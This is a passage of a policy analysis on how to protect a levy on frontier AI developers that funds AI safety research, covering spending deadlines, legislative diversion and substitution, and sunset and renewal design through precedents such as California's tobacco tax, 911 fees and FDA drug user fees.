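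The apportionment exemption has a precedent in the Nuclear Waste Fund. The 1982 act makes appropriations from the fund available without apportionment, according to a spending schedule reproduced in OpenOMB's *Nuclear Waste Disposal*. The exemption hasn't helped the repository, because Congress appropriates so little, but a similar exemption for the levy would remove the budget office's power to attach footnotes to research money.

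Obligating money means committing it legally, usually by signing a grant. If the levy raised $100 million and the director signed only $30 million of grants in time, the Treasury would owe the Institute the $50 million needed to reach the 80% target. Setting the target at 80% leaves the director free to reject weak proposals. Because the shortfall goes to the Institute, a freeze would only change who awards the grants.

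The Institute would be a non-profit like PCORI. It should award the money through open competition and peer review, which also helps defend the levy against compelled-subsidy claims. It needs a small guaranteed share of the levy every year, perhaps 10%, to keep staff and reviewers ready for when a transfer arrives.

The words "shall pay" matter because of *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020). A statute said the government "shall pay" insurers for some of their losses, but Congress later refused to provide the money. The Supreme Court held that the promise was still binding and the insurers could sue for about $12 billion in the Court of Federal Claims. The Institute would have a similar claim to a fixed sum, but a scientist with an undecided application would not, because she could not show that she would have won a grant.

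The statute should also bar the director from cancelling a grant because the agency's priorities have changed. Congress included such a ban for the Energy Department in its 2026 appropriations, according to the EFI Foundation (2026). The department had cancelled 345 projects in 2025 and obligated only 2% of the roughly $80 billion it had available for science and energy innovation.

Even with this clause, a Treasury Secretary could refuse to make the transfer, and the Institute might then wait years for a judgment. The insurers claimed payments for 2014 to 2016 and won in 2020. Few research teams could stay together that long without pay.

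The Institute's independence could also be challenged in court. In 1995 the Supreme Court treated Amtrak, the passenger railway, as part of the government for First Amendment purposes, partly because the president appointed most of its board. If government officials appointed most of the Institute's board, a court might decide that its members were federal officers and had to be appointed and supervised as such. Universities and scientific societies could appoint most of the board instead, though this would make the Institute less accountable to the public.

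A deadline also cannot make a director spend money well. A director who wanted to avoid the transfer could reach 80% by giving one large contract to a friendly company for research of little value. This would be harder if the director's own grants required peer review and money awarded without it did not count towards the 80%.

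## Keeping legislatures from taking the money or offsetting it

A release clause works against officials who refuse to spend, but the legislature can rewrite it in next year's budget. A legislature that is short of money can take the levy's proceeds (diversion), or leave the levy alone and cut general funding for the same purpose (substitution).

Suppose a government already spends $80 million a year of general revenue on AI safety research and then introduces a $100 million levy on developers. Research funding should rise to $180 million. It will rise by only $40 million, to $120 million, if the legislature moves $60 million of the levy to prisons, or if it spends the whole levy on research but cuts general funding for research by $60 million.

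| $ million a year | Before the levy | As intended | Diversion | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General funding for research | 80 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| Levy collected | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Levy money spent on research | 0 | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Total for research | 80 | 180 | 120 | 120 |

An auditor can quickly find diversion because it appears in the levy's accounts, usually as a transfer to the general fund or a charge for an unrelated programme. Substitution is harder to detect because the levy's accounts correctly show every dollar going to research. The legislature makes the cut in a different part of the budget and can always say that it would have done so anyway. It may not even need to cut. If general funding would have grown to $140 million without the levy but instead stays at $80 million, researchers lose the same $60 million, and no budget document records the loss.

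### California's tobacco tax

California's Proposition 99 led to the best-documented fight over a levy with a reserved research share. The measure, which voters approved in November 1988, added 25 cents to the tax on a pack of cigarettes. It reserved 20% of the revenue for programmes to reduce tobacco use (*A Special Role for Lawyers in a Social Norm Change Movement*) and 5% for research on tobacco-related disease, which the University of California managed. Most of the rest went to medical care for people who couldn't pay. The tax raised roughly $500 million a year at first, so the research share was about $25 million.

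The drafters had expected trouble, so the measure required the state to use the money to add to existing services, not to replace general funding. The legislature could amend the measure only by a four-fifths vote in each house, and only in ways consistent with its purposes.

During the recession of the early 1990s, the legislature began to pay for medical programmes, such as health checks for children, out of the education account, on the theory that clinic staff would also talk to patients about smoking. Medical care was expensive, and doctors and hospitals had experienced lobbyists, while the education and research accounts had few defenders in the capitol. In 1992 Governor Pete Wilson's administration withheld money for the state's anti-smoking advertisements. The American Lung Association sued, and a judge ruled that the administration had to run the campaign the legislature had funded.

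In 1994 the legislature went further and moved more than $100 million over two years from the education and research accounts into medical care. Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights and other health groups sued and won in the trial court. The legislature then tried to authorize the transfers with a 1995 act, Senate Bill 493, which amended Proposition 99 and got the necessary four-fifths vote.

The health groups sued again. In *Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights v. State of California* (1996), the Court of Appeal agreed with the trial judge that the act was invalid. Voters had decided how much each purpose should get, and the amendment violated that decision by emptying two accounts to fill a third. The state still had a respectable argument, because medical care was one of the purposes voters had approved. By the time of the ruling, the legislature had restored the two accounts' funding in the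 1996 budget. The ruling did not recover the money clinics had already spent under earlier budgets.

The health groups won because voters had approved Proposition 99. California's constitution doesn't let the legislature amend a voter-approved statute without voters' approval unless the statute allows it. If the legislature had passed Proposition 99 as an ordinary law, Senate Bill 493 would have changed the percentages, and the groups would have had no grounds to sue. This is a strong argument for passing a California AI levy by ballot initiative despite the cost of the campaign. A federal levy couldn't be protected this way because there are no national ballot initiatives.

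Proposition 99 was weaker against two other problems. One was that its success in reducing smoking also reduced its revenue. Adult smoking in California fell from 22.7% in 1988 to 14.0% in 2006, so the 5% of the tax that went to research funded less work every year.

The other was substitution, which became obvious with a later tobacco tax, Proposition 56 of 2016. It added $2 a pack, mostly for Medi-Cal, the state's health programme for people on low incomes, and it too barred using the money to replace general funding. Governor Jerry Brown's next budget proposed to use about $1.2 billion of it to cover growth in Medi-Cal's ordinary costs. Doctors and dentists, who had campaigned for the tax expecting higher payments, protested. The administration could answer that it had not cut general funding and was only using the tax for new costs. Doctors got part of the money in the final budget through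 bargaining, not because a court enforced the clause.

### Emergency-call fees

Congress has tried to stop states from diverting the 911 fees on telephone bills, mainly by exposing states that do. Since 2009 the FCC has had to report to Congress every year on how states use the fees.

| Calendar year | States the FCC identified | Amount diverted | Share of fees collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Montana, Nevada, New Jersey, New York, Rhode Island, West Virginia (and the U.S. Virgin Islands) | almost $285 million | 9.7% |
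| 2018 | Nevada, New Jersey, New York, Rhode Island, West Virginia | $197.9 million | about 7.6% |
| 2023 | Nevada, New Jersey, New York | $215.7 million | 5.35% |

The 2017 figures come from the Benton Institute's *FCC Issues Annual Report on State 911 Fees* (2018), the 2018 figures from the FCC (2019), and the 2023 figures from the FCC's sixteenth annual report (2024). That report found that all three states spent some of the money on public safety programmes unrelated to 911. New Jersey and New York also spent some on uses outside public safety or uses they didn't specify.

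Public embarrassment may have worked on the states with the least at stake. Montana had dropped off the list by 2018, and Rhode Island and West Virginia by 2023. But Nevada, New Jersey and New York appear every time, and the total taken was higher in 2023 than in 2018. The share taken fell only because all the states together collected about 50% more.

Congress tightened the rules in December 2020. It gave the FCC 180 days to define acceptable uses of the fees and added a new condition to federal 911 grants, according to the FCC's *Information Collection Being Reviewed by the Federal Communications Commission Under Delegated Authority*. The new rules deserve little credit for the shorter list, because Montana left it before they existed and Rhode Island had already moved its fee into a restricted account under a 2019 state law.

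The grants were probably too small to deter states from diverting fees. States that divert fees can't receive the grants, but the main round, in 2019, distributed only about $109 million nationwide, and three states diverted about twice that in 2023 alone. A penalty for diverting an AI levy has to cost the legislature at least as much as it would gain from the diversion, and losing a grant usually costs less.

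### Ratepayers' money in Connecticut

Having paid a levy does little to help people sue over its diversion, as a Connecticut case shows. The state's electricity customers pay small charges on their bills to fund energy efficiency and clean energy. In 2017, during a budget crisis, the legislature moved $77.5 million of this money into the general fund for each of the next two fiscal years, and later reduced the second transfer to $67.5 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut Wins Suit Over Energy Fund Transfer to General Fund* (2020).

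Environmental groups, individual customers and businesses that insulate homes sued in May 2018. They argued that customers pay the charges under utility tariffs (a utility's published terms for selling electricity), and that these tariffs were contracts the state had broken. The trial judge found no promise to customers in the tariffs or state law that the money would stay out of the general fund, according to Save the Sound (2020), an environmental group on the plaintiffs' side.

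The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, agreed in June 2020. It held that the plaintiffs had no contractual right to stop the transfer, as Justia's *Colon de Mejias v. Lamont* (2020) summarises. They also had no property interest in the funds, because the money no longer belonged to customers once they paid their bills.

The plaintiffs also argued that the transfer had in effect turned the charge into a tax that was unequal because customers of municipal utilities didn't have to pay it. The court answered that the transfer only allocated revenue the state already had. The claim therefore failed under the usual rule against taxpayers' lawsuits over government spending, according to Climate Case Chart's *Colon de Mejias v. Malloy*.

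A frontier developer would get the same answer if a state spent its research levy on roads. The developer could still argue that the levy had been a fee and no longer worked like one, but a court that agreed might strike down the levy, which wouldn't return any money to research.

Holland & Knight's *Energy Fund Raids Have Stopped* (2019), which quotes one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, puts the total taken at $145 million and reports that the legislature ended its 2019 session without returning any of it, although the state had a surplus.

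### Patent fees that the patent office couldn't spend

Congress has diverted fees without transferring them anywhere. Inventors pay the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office to examine their applications, and the fees cover its costs. From the early 1990s, Congress often barred the Office from spending all it collected. If the Office took in $2.1 billion and Congress let it spend $2 billion, the other $100 million stayed in the Treasury. That money still belonged to the Office on paper, but the Office couldn't use it, and in the budget it offset spending on other programmes in the same bill.

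Estimates put the total over two decades at about $1 billion. Meanwhile, the backlog of unexamined applications grew to more than 600,000. Inventor Miguel Figueroa sued for a refund, arguing that Congress had no power to charge patent fees and then spend them elsewhere. The federal appeals court that hears patent cases rejected his claim in 2006, mainly because courts give Congress wide freedom to set patent fees.

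The patent reform act of 2011 created a reserve fund for fees collected above the Patent and Trademark Office's appropriation. Only the Office may use the fund, but it still needs an appropriation to take money out. Senator Tom Coburn had proposed a fund that the Office could spend without one, but appropriators did not want to lose control of the money, and the Senate set his amendment aside by 50 votes to 48. In 2013, automatic budget cuts kept the Office from spending nearly $150 million in fees, despite the reserve fund.

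A research levy with a permanent appropriation avoids this form of diversion, because no yearly bill limits spending to less than developers have paid. Congress could still use a line in an appropriations act to block some of the spending for a year. This is common with mandatory programmes, and appropriators call it a "CHIMP" (changes in mandatory programmes). It frees money for other programmes, as the patent limit did.

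### How much of an earmarked dollar sticks

Economists have tried to measure substitution by comparing governments that earmark revenue with governments that don't. They want to estimate how much spending on the named purpose rises for each earmarked dollar, which would be 40 cents in the example above.

In *The Effect of Earmarked Revenues on the Level and Composition of Expenditures* (1992), Richard Dye and Therese McGuire made one of the first serious attempts to measure how earmarking affects spending. They compared spending across American states with different amounts of earmarked revenue. An extra earmarked dollar usually raised spending on its purpose by well under a dollar, though the effect differed between purposes. This comparison can overstate the effect of earmarks, because a state whose voters care about schools may both earmark money for schools and spend more on them for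 other reasons.

Lotteries allow a better test, because states started them in different years and promised the profits to different causes. William Evans and Ping Zhang, in *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures* (2007), followed states over time and found that each lottery dollar earmarked for schools raised school spending by roughly 50 to 80 cents. Legislatures offset the rest by giving schools less from general taxes than they otherwise would have.

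Newer work suggests that a rise in total funding can hide cuts to some programs. *Supplement or Supplant?* (2020), by Elizabeth Bell, Wesley Wehde and Madeleine Stucky, compared each state that earmarked lottery money for universities between 1990 and 2009 with a weighted mix of other states that had followed similar trends before the earmark. State funding for higher education rose by about 5%. Scholarships based on grades more than doubled, but aid based on financial need fell by about 12%. An AI safety levy could have the same effect inside a research budget. If the levy paid for testing models' ability to help with cyberattacks, the legislature might stop funding that field itself and also trim its support for slower work on how models reason.

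I am not confident that the lottery estimates apply to AI safety, where the offset could be larger or smaller. Schools have parents and teachers' unions to defend their general funding, and AI safety researchers have nobody comparable. But if general funding for the research is only $10 million when a $100 million levy begins, the legislature can cut at most $10 million. The larger loss would come later, from withheld increases that the legislature would otherwise have made.

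Companies that have to pay the levy may also cut their voluntary funding, such as the more than $10 million that several of the leading developers put into a shared fund for outside safety research in 2023.

### Britain's gambling levy

Since 6 April 2025, every licensed gambling operator in Great Britain has owed a statutory levy for research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm. Online operators pay 1.1% of gross gambling yield, which is roughly stakes minus winnings paid out. Casinos and betting shops on the high street pay 0.5%, and a few other businesses pay 0.1% or 0.2%, according to the Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *Statutory gambling levy*. The levy replaced a system in which operators had to donate to an approved charity but could choose the amount.

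Murray (2025), a minister, told Parliament in December that the levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, subject to final checks. Half goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. Most of the research money goes through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of science, and a small part goes to the Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry and collects the levy.

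UKRI's *UK’s largest independent gambling harms research centre launches* gives the research share for 2025–26 as £22.1 million and doesn't explain why this is less than £24 million, a fifth of £120 million. The money has paid for 32 quick reviews of existing evidence, 19 research partnerships and a new centre led by four universities. This is a large and fast expansion for a field that used to depend on voluntary industry funding.

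No law fixes the 20% share, though people often describe it as guaranteed. *The Gambling Levy Regulations 2025* (2025) set the rates and the payment date and rely on a strong sanction (an operator that doesn't pay generally loses its licence), but they don't mention shares. Section 123 of the *Gambling Act 2005* (2005) only requires the Commission to spend the money on purposes related to gambling addiction, other gambling harms, or the licensing objectives, with the consent of the Treasury and the culture secretary.

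The government therefore decides the split and can change it. A board of officials recommends the percentages, and the two departments make the final decision, according to DCMS's *Gambling Levy Programme Board* (2025). They could move ten percentage points from research to treatment without a vote in Parliament, and research would lose about £12 million a year. Murray has said that the government will keep the distribution under review as evidence accumulates. There may be good reasons to adjust it, since nobody yet knows how much gambling research is worth funding. But treatment has patients waiting, and California's experience suggests that research will lose money to treatment in a bad budget year.

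The list of purposes is also loose. One of the licensing objectives is to keep crime out of gambling. In its 2026–27 budget, the Gambling Commission has £2.8 million of levy money for its own research and a separate £7 million government grant for work on illegal markets. On a plain reading of section 123, ministers could lawfully substitute levy money for the grant, though nothing suggests that they plan to.

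The change of system also left a funding gap. Some charities had relied on the industry's voluntary payments, and the new public funders were slow to choose whom to support. Civil Society's *Short-term fund ‘rapidly’ set up after gambling levy raises £120m* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the government hurriedly opened a fund to support such charities for three months. A levy that replaces voluntary grants to AI safety groups should start paying out before those grants end.

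### What each protection stops

The usual protections mostly guard against diversion. Only some can be made to work against substitution, and each of them has a price.

| Protection | Against diversion | Against substitution | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional text | Strong once the money is in the fund | None, unless it sets a minimum for general funding | Out of reach for a federal levy |
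| Trust with named beneficiaries | Strong only if the legislature can't amend the trust | None | Courts may decide that no real trust exists |
| Contracts | Strong for sums already promised | None | Covers only existing commitments |
| Refund to payers | Removes the legislature's gain | Works if cuts also trigger it | Payers may welcome a diversion |
| Automatic suspension | Removes the gain from future years | Works if tied to general funding | Can end the research it protects |
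| Fixed shares by law | Stops shifts between the levy's own purposes | None | An ordinary law can change them |

Several states have put earmarks for transport into their constitutions. Illinois voters did so in 2016, and in 2022 the state's Supreme Court let road builders proceed with a lawsuit against Cook County for spending transport taxes on other things. The builders had the enforceable right that Connecticut's customers lacked. Connecticut's voters approved a similar amendment in 2018, but it covers only transport, so the legislature can still take money from the energy funds. Such amendments usually protect money only after it reaches the fund, so a legislature can still reduce what it sends there.

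A constitution can also deal with substitution by guaranteeing the general funding itself. California voters did this for schools with Proposition 98, on the same day they approved the tobacco tax. They seem very unlikely to do the same for AI safety research.

Calling a fund a trust protects it less than drafters hope. In 2000 Ohio used money from its settlement with tobacco companies to endow a foundation for preventing smoking. In 2008 the legislature abolished the foundation and took about $230 million for other uses. The foundation's defenders argued that the money was in an irrevocable trust, but in 2010 the Ohio Supreme Court disagreed and let the state keep it. A trust is much safer if an outside trustee already holds the money under a deed that the legislature didn't write and can't amend.

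Contracts protect the money when the promise is explicit. New York and New Jersey promised buyers of Port Authority bonds that they would limit the use of the authority's revenue for passenger trains. When the states repealed the promise, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the repeal in *United States Trust Co. v. New Jersey* (1977). The bondholders had relied on a specific written promise when they lent the money, which Connecticut's customers could not show. A state could make similar promises in its research grants. If it signs five-year agreements and sets the full amount aside at the start, a later legislature can take only the money that hasn't yet been promised. The Constitution's Contract Clause binds states, not Congress, but a federal grant agreement can still support a claim for money.

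A refund clause would give payers a right to sue, which they didn't have in Connecticut. If the legislature diverted $60 million, developers could claim $60 million back in proportion to what they had paid, so the treasury would gain nothing. But a developer that disliked the research would have a reason to lobby for the diversion. Refunding only half would weaken this incentive but let the legislature keep $30 million. The legislature could also repeal the refund in the same bill that diverts the money, though it would have to do so openly, and developers would have a financial reason to object.

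The most direct way to discourage substitution is to suspend the levy automatically. The statute sets a minimum for general funding, and developers stop paying if the legislature goes below it, much as American drug user-fee law ties its fees to conditions on spending. In the opening example, with a minimum of $80 million, the $60 million cut would cost the government $100 million in levy revenue. But research funding would then fall to $20 million, a quarter of what it was before the levy. The threat of suspension deters only legislators who want the research, and it lets opponents end the levy with a small cut. A sliding reduction is safer. If general funding fell 10% below the minimum, the levy would also fall by 10%, giving both payers and researchers a reason to complain early.

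Fixed shares of levy revenue are easy to set and worth having if they are written into the statute. A levy that pays for both testing and research should reserve a percentage for research, because testing has deadlines and customers. The levy's list of permitted purposes should also be narrower than the one for Washington State's technology surcharge.

The most practical defence for a federal levy may be to commit the money quickly through multi-year grants, rather than build a large reserve, so that it spends less time where Congress can reach it. Appropriators will notice a fund that holds $300 million at the end of a year. They can take much less if researchers have already signed contracts for all but $20 million of it.

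## Setting the levy's term and its renewal

Quick grant-making protects money developers have already paid, but the statute must also set how long they keep paying. It can impose the levy indefinitely, for a fixed term, or indefinitely with a required review every few years.

The levy's term determines who has to get a bill through Congress. Developers who want to end a permanent levy need a majority in both houses and the president's signature. If the levy has a sunset, its supporters need the same to renew it, and developers only have to wait. A single committee chair may be able to end the levy by never scheduling the renewal bill.

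Shorter terms give payers more opportunities to block renewal. Suppose, for illustration, that each renewal has a 90% chance of passing on time. With a ten-year term, the levy needs two renewals to run for 30 years and has an 81% chance of doing so without a lapse. With a five-year term, it needs five renewals, and the chance falls to 59%.

Sunset clauses are common because they win legislators' votes. A legislator who doubts the research is worth the money may agree to try the levy for five years. An end date also makes sense for AI because nobody knows which companies will train frontier models in 2036 or whether computing power will still be a good measure of risk.

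A permanent levy with regular reviews deals with that uncertainty without giving payers an end date. An outside evaluator might report to Congress every five years, and developers would keep paying unless Congress changed the law. But the obligation to pay must not depend on the review, or a review could end the payments, as happened with the nuclear waste fee. A review that cannot stop payments is easy to ignore, so a sceptical legislator may insist on a sunset.

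### Fees that drug companies ask Congress to renew

The fees that drug companies pay to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) probably have the best renewal record among American levies with a sunset. Congress introduced them in 1992 because the agency was taking too long to decide on new drugs (Congressional Research Service, 2008). A company pays one fee when it applies for approval and a yearly fee for each approved product. In the 2025 fiscal year the agency collected about $1.46 billion, and fees covered 77% of the cost of reviewing drugs, according to FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*.

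Congress grants the authority for five years at a time and has renewed it six times. The only gap came in 1997, when the first renewal became law about seven weeks after the first term ended.

Before each renewal, FDA and the industry negotiate performance goals, such as deadlines for deciding on applications. Congress has generally accepted these agreements unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). When makers of generic drugs began paying similar fees in 2012, FDA promised to act on 90% of the backlogged applications within five years, and it acted on 98%.

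Payers therefore have something to lose if the fees lapse. In October 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, usually the first to oppose a new charge, asked Congress to renew the fees early. Its *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) warned that a lapse could slow reviews and disrupt drug development. It credited the fees with cutting review times from an average of more than 29 months in 1992 to a median of 12 months for standard applications today.

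The comparison is generous, because it sets an average against a median and FDA has also changed how it reviews drugs. But payers' beliefs matter more for renewal. Payers also know the limits of the bargain: "It buys timely reviews and more FDA reviewers. It does not buy yes," a consultant said in BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind*.

### The minimum of general funding

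Congress meant the fees to add to general funding, so the law lets FDA collect and spend the fees each year only if three conditions are met. The agency's general appropriation for salaries and expenses must at least match its 1997 level, adjusted for inflation. FDA must also spend at least as much general funding on drug review as it did in 1997, with the same adjustment. An appropriations act must also specify the amount of the fees.

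The threat is serious because the fees at risk far exceed what a cut would save. In 2025, the FDA had to spend at least $287.6 million of general funding on drug review, and it spent $399 million. Cutting that spending by $112 million would have put the year's $1.46 billion in fees at risk.

However, the minimum is low because it rises only with consumer prices, while the programme has grown much faster. It equals about 16% of the cost of drug review in 2025. FDA's whole general appropriation for salaries and expenses was more than twice what the law required.

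Fees paid for 7% of the drug review programme in 1993 and 77% in 2025, but this doesn't prove that they replaced general spending. General spending on drug review was almost 40% higher in 2025 than in 1997, after inflation, and fees grew even more. A similar minimum for AI safety research, tied to an earlier year's general spending and adjusted for inflation, would prevent a deep cut but wouldn't guarantee increases.

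Spending conditions can also shift a budget cut onto work that fees don't support. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers With House FY 2026* reports that, according to agency employees, a House funding bill might force FDA to reduce such work so that it could spend enough general funding on drug review. FDA now wants to change some of the conditions. The industry warns that this could make the agency more dependent on fees, according to *PDUFA VIII* (Gingery, 2026).

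Requiring an appropriations act to set the amount has caused a smaller problem. FDA still holds almost $79 million that it can't spend, because in earlier years it collected more than the appropriations acts for those years had provided for. Congress has since changed the wording so that FDA can use any later excess.

### The 2027 renewal

The current term ends on 30 September 2027. FDA published its proposed agreement with the industry in August 2026, after more than a year of negotiation, and must send Congress a final version by 15 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). The proposal includes new meetings between companies and FDA about manufacturing problems. It also includes a fee incentive for running clinical trials in the United States, according to Mondaq's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026).

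Democrats will take control of the Senate in January, according to Holland & Knight (2026), so the committee chair who had been preparing for the renewal of the FDA's user fees will lose his post. An FDA official still expects Congress to renew them (RAPS, *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*).

That confidence is reasonable because legislators regard the bill as one that must pass. That status also attracts other proposals. Holland & Knight's *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization* (2026) lists several that might be added, including rules for AI in medical products. A research levy with a sunset would probably attract them too. Each renewal would let developers ask for something else in the bill, such as weaker reporting duties, in return for not opposing the levy.

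### Twenty-six years without the Superfund taxes

The companies that paid the Superfund taxes had no comparable reason to want them renewed. The 1980 law taxed crude oil and several dozen chemicals to fund the cleanup of toxic sites, especially where the government couldn't find a responsible company able to pay. The taxes lapsed for more than a year in the mid-1980s before Congress renewed them and added a tax on corporate income.

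When the taxes expired again at the end of 1995, chemical companies and their allies in Congress wanted the liability rules changed before any renewal. Under those rules, a company that had dumped some of the waste at a site could have to pay for cleaning up all of it. Congress couldn't agree on the changes, so it didn't renew the taxes, and the companies stopped paying without having to win a vote.

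The fund's reserve of billions of dollars hid the damage for several years. As the reserve ran down, Congress used more general revenue. The government finished building cleanup works at more than 80 sites a year in the late 1990s and about 40 a year in the early 2000s. The remaining sites were often larger and more difficult, so the lapse explains only part of the decline.

Congress restored the chemical taxes in the infrastructure law of November 2021, at twice the old rates. Companies started paying in July 2022. Estimators expected the taxes to raise about $14.5 billion over ten years, which legislators could count as offsetting the law's cost. The chemical industry still opposed the taxes, so Congress's need for revenue is the more likely explanation for their return.

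A second law, passed in 2022, restored the oil tax with no end date, but the chemical taxes expire at the end of 2031. Congress would therefore have to pass a law to end the oil tax or to extend the chemical taxes.

A research programme funded by a levy would recover less easily from a lapse of this length than a cleanup programme. The toxic waste was still there in 2022, but researchers who lose their funding find other jobs within a year or two.

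### Heating oil, propane and medical research

A levy can lapse even when the industry wants it. In 2000 Congress let heating-oil businesses set up the National Oilheat Research Alliance, funded by a charge of 0.2 cents a gallon. The money paid for research on burners, training for technicians, and consumer education that helped dealers keep their customers. The alliance's authority expired in February 2010. The industry lobbied to restore it, but Congress took four years to do so.

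Congress revived the levy in a few pages of the 2014 farm bill. It also required that at least 30% of the money go to research, development and demonstration, after federal auditors had found that the alliance spent only a small share on research. Renewal can therefore improve an earmark, although it also puts the earmark at risk. The 2018 farm bill extended the levy for about ten years.

The similar propane levy, which Congress authorised in 1996, has no end date. Instead, the law limits the Propane Education and Research Council to paying for research, training and safety if the price of propane, measured over five years, rises more than 10.1% above an index of competing fuels.

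The Commerce Department found in 2009 that the price had passed this limit, so the council had to stop its consumer advertising, while collection and research continued. Congress changed the price comparison in 2014, and the council later resumed advertising. This kind of trigger suits a research levy better than a sunset because it reduces the least essential spending first. For AI, the statute could suspend spending on conferences and outreach whenever the levy reached its maximum rate.

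The levy on insurers and employers' health plans that supports the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute was due to expire in 2019, and the trust fund's authority ran out on 30 September. Congress kept the fund going with short extensions, then renewed both it and the levy for ten years in a year-end spending law that December. Some health plans had assumed the levy was over and stopped counting their members for it, so the tax authorities had to give them some leeway. Patient groups and research organisations led the campaign for renewal, which shows that a levy's beneficiaries can sometimes get it renewed when its payers don't campaign for it.

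### How California kept its electricity research charge

California's electricity research charge expired too, but the state's utilities regulator had a replacement ready. In 1996 the legislature ordered the three large private utilities to add a small charge to customers' bills to fund energy efficiency, renewable energy and research. The original authority ran until 2001, and the legislature extended it until 1 January 2012 under the name Public Goods Charge.

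In 2011 California's Legislative Analyst's Office recommended that the state continue to invest in the research. Supporters had a majority but not the two thirds that a state tax needs. Governor Jerry Brown then wrote to ask the California Public Utilities Commission to keep such programmes going under its own authority.

The commission created the Electric Program Investment Charge (EPIC) on 15 December 2011. Customers began paying it 17 days later, when the old charge ended. The commission collected the money subject to refund until May 2012, when it settled the details and set the charge at $162 million a year through 2020. This matched the old charge without the part for energy efficiency.

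The commission seems to have designed the programme with a lawsuit in mind. Every project had to have the potential to make electricity cheaper, safer or more reliable for customers of the three utilities, and publicly owned utilities could not benefit from the grants. The state energy commission would manage 80% of the money and the utilities 20%. The utilities would hand over money for a grant only after the grant was approved, to keep the state budget from absorbing the money.

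Southern California Edison, one of the three utilities, sued. It argued that the regulator had no power to create the charge, had handed too much authority to the energy commission, and had imposed a tax that only the legislature could impose. In *Southern California Edison Co. v. Public Utilities Commission*, the court rejected each of these arguments.

Justice Aldrich started from the commission's constitutional power over utilities, which lets it do anything closely related to regulating them unless a statute specifically forbids it. He rejected Edison's argument that the legislature had forbidden the charge by declining to renew the old one, because a bill can fail for many reasons.

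He could point to an earlier case in which the legislature did prohibit a program. In April 2008 the commission created an institute to fund climate research with money from utility customers. Three months later the legislature passed a bill that barred the commission from carrying out the plan or adopting a similar one. The legislature passed no such bill against EPIC. Within weeks of the commission's final decision on EPIC, it created a state fund to hold the money, and in 2013 it set rules for grants and a ceiling of $162 million.

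The wording of the old sunset also helped the regulator, because only the provision that funded the charge had expired. The rest of the section still declared research to be state policy and required the commission to order the utilities to collect charges for it.

On the tax question, Aldrich noted that Proposition 26 applies to a "change in state statute", and the commission had not changed a statute. He also held that the charge was a regulatory fee, because the research was for the customers who paid. Edison argued that the whole state would benefit, but Aldrich thought an incidental public benefit made no difference.

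This was the weakest part of the opinion, since new energy technology spreads well beyond the customers of three companies. Southern California Edison described EPIC in its planning document as a replacement for the expiring charge, and most customers would have seen it that way. But legally it had to be a new programme, and the commission had deliberately made it narrower than the old one.

The CPUC (2014) announced its court victory on 28 May, when the opinion was unpublished and other litigants generally couldn't cite it. The court certified the opinion for publication on 18 June, according to Climate Case Chart's *Southern California Edison Co. v. California Public Utilities Commission*. In 2020 the commission extended the charge until 2030.

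### When a regulator can rescue a lapsed levy

The California commission succeeded because it had authority that didn't expire with the levy. Aldrich compared the commission to the California Supreme Court in 1998, after a governor had vetoed the bill authorising most of the state bar's dues. The court ordered lawyers to pay for the disciplinary system anyway, because it has its own authority over lawyers' discipline.

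The commission also already regulated the payers and could put the charge on a monthly bill, and the legislature approved afterwards. Without that approval, EPIC might have ended like the climate institute. A regulator with enough power to save a levy can also end one, as federal energy regulators did when they phased out the surcharge that supported the Gas Research Institute.

No federal agency could do the same for an AI levy unless Congress clearly authorized it. If Congress let the levy expire, the Commerce Department would need another source of money to continue the research.

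The original statute can allow the department to keep collecting the levy for two more years, at no more than the last rate, if Congress has not voted on renewal by the end of the term. This would give Congress time to act and researchers time to finish their grants. Opponents would fairly object that the sunset is two years later than stated, so the drafter may have to offer a shorter first term in exchange.

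Following the structure that helped in California is politically easier. The end date should apply only to the charge, so that the research programme, its rules and the authority to spend the remaining money stay in force. In the Great American AI Act draft, by contrast, the whole section expires after three years.

### Patashnik's account and the renewal record

In *Putting Trust in the US Budget* (2000), the political scientist Eric Patashnik compared federal trust funds for pensions, health insurance, roads, airports and toxic waste to find out why Congress keeps some promises about earmarked money and breaks others. He argues that an earmark is one Congress's attempt to bind later ones, and that whether it holds depends more on politics than on law.

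The promise to spend a levy on its stated purpose is strongest when the people who pay also benefit. Workers who pay payroll taxes plan their retirement around the pension, and drivers who pay fuel taxes expect roads. Politicians know that both groups would feel cheated if the money went elsewhere. Superfund's taxpayers had no such claim on the money, because their taxes cleaned up sites for other people's benefit.

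The renewal records only partly support this:

| Levy | Term | Lapse | What brought it back | What payers got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug user fees | Five years | About seven weeks in 1997 | A renewal negotiated with payers | Faster decisions |
| Superfund chemical taxes | Fixed terms | 1996 to mid-2022 | Congress's need for revenue | Very little |
| Heating-oil levy | Fixed terms | 2010 to 2014 | The farm bill | Research, training and marketing |
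| Propane levy | No end date | None | Not needed | Research, training and marketing |
| Medical research levy | About ten years | Under three months, mostly bridged | A year-end spending law | Some useful evidence |
| California electricity charge | Fixed terms | None in collection | The regulator | Research meant to cut costs |

Drug fees and Superfund fit Patashnik's account well. So does the nuclear waste fee, which utilities challenged only after the government stopped work on the repository they were paying for.

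Payers' support seems to protect a levy best when a lapse would hurt them quickly. If the FDA had to dismiss reviewers, drug companies would notice within months. The heating-oil levy lapsed for four years even though its payers valued it, because they had no urgent need for it. A dealer could sell fuel all winter without the alliance.

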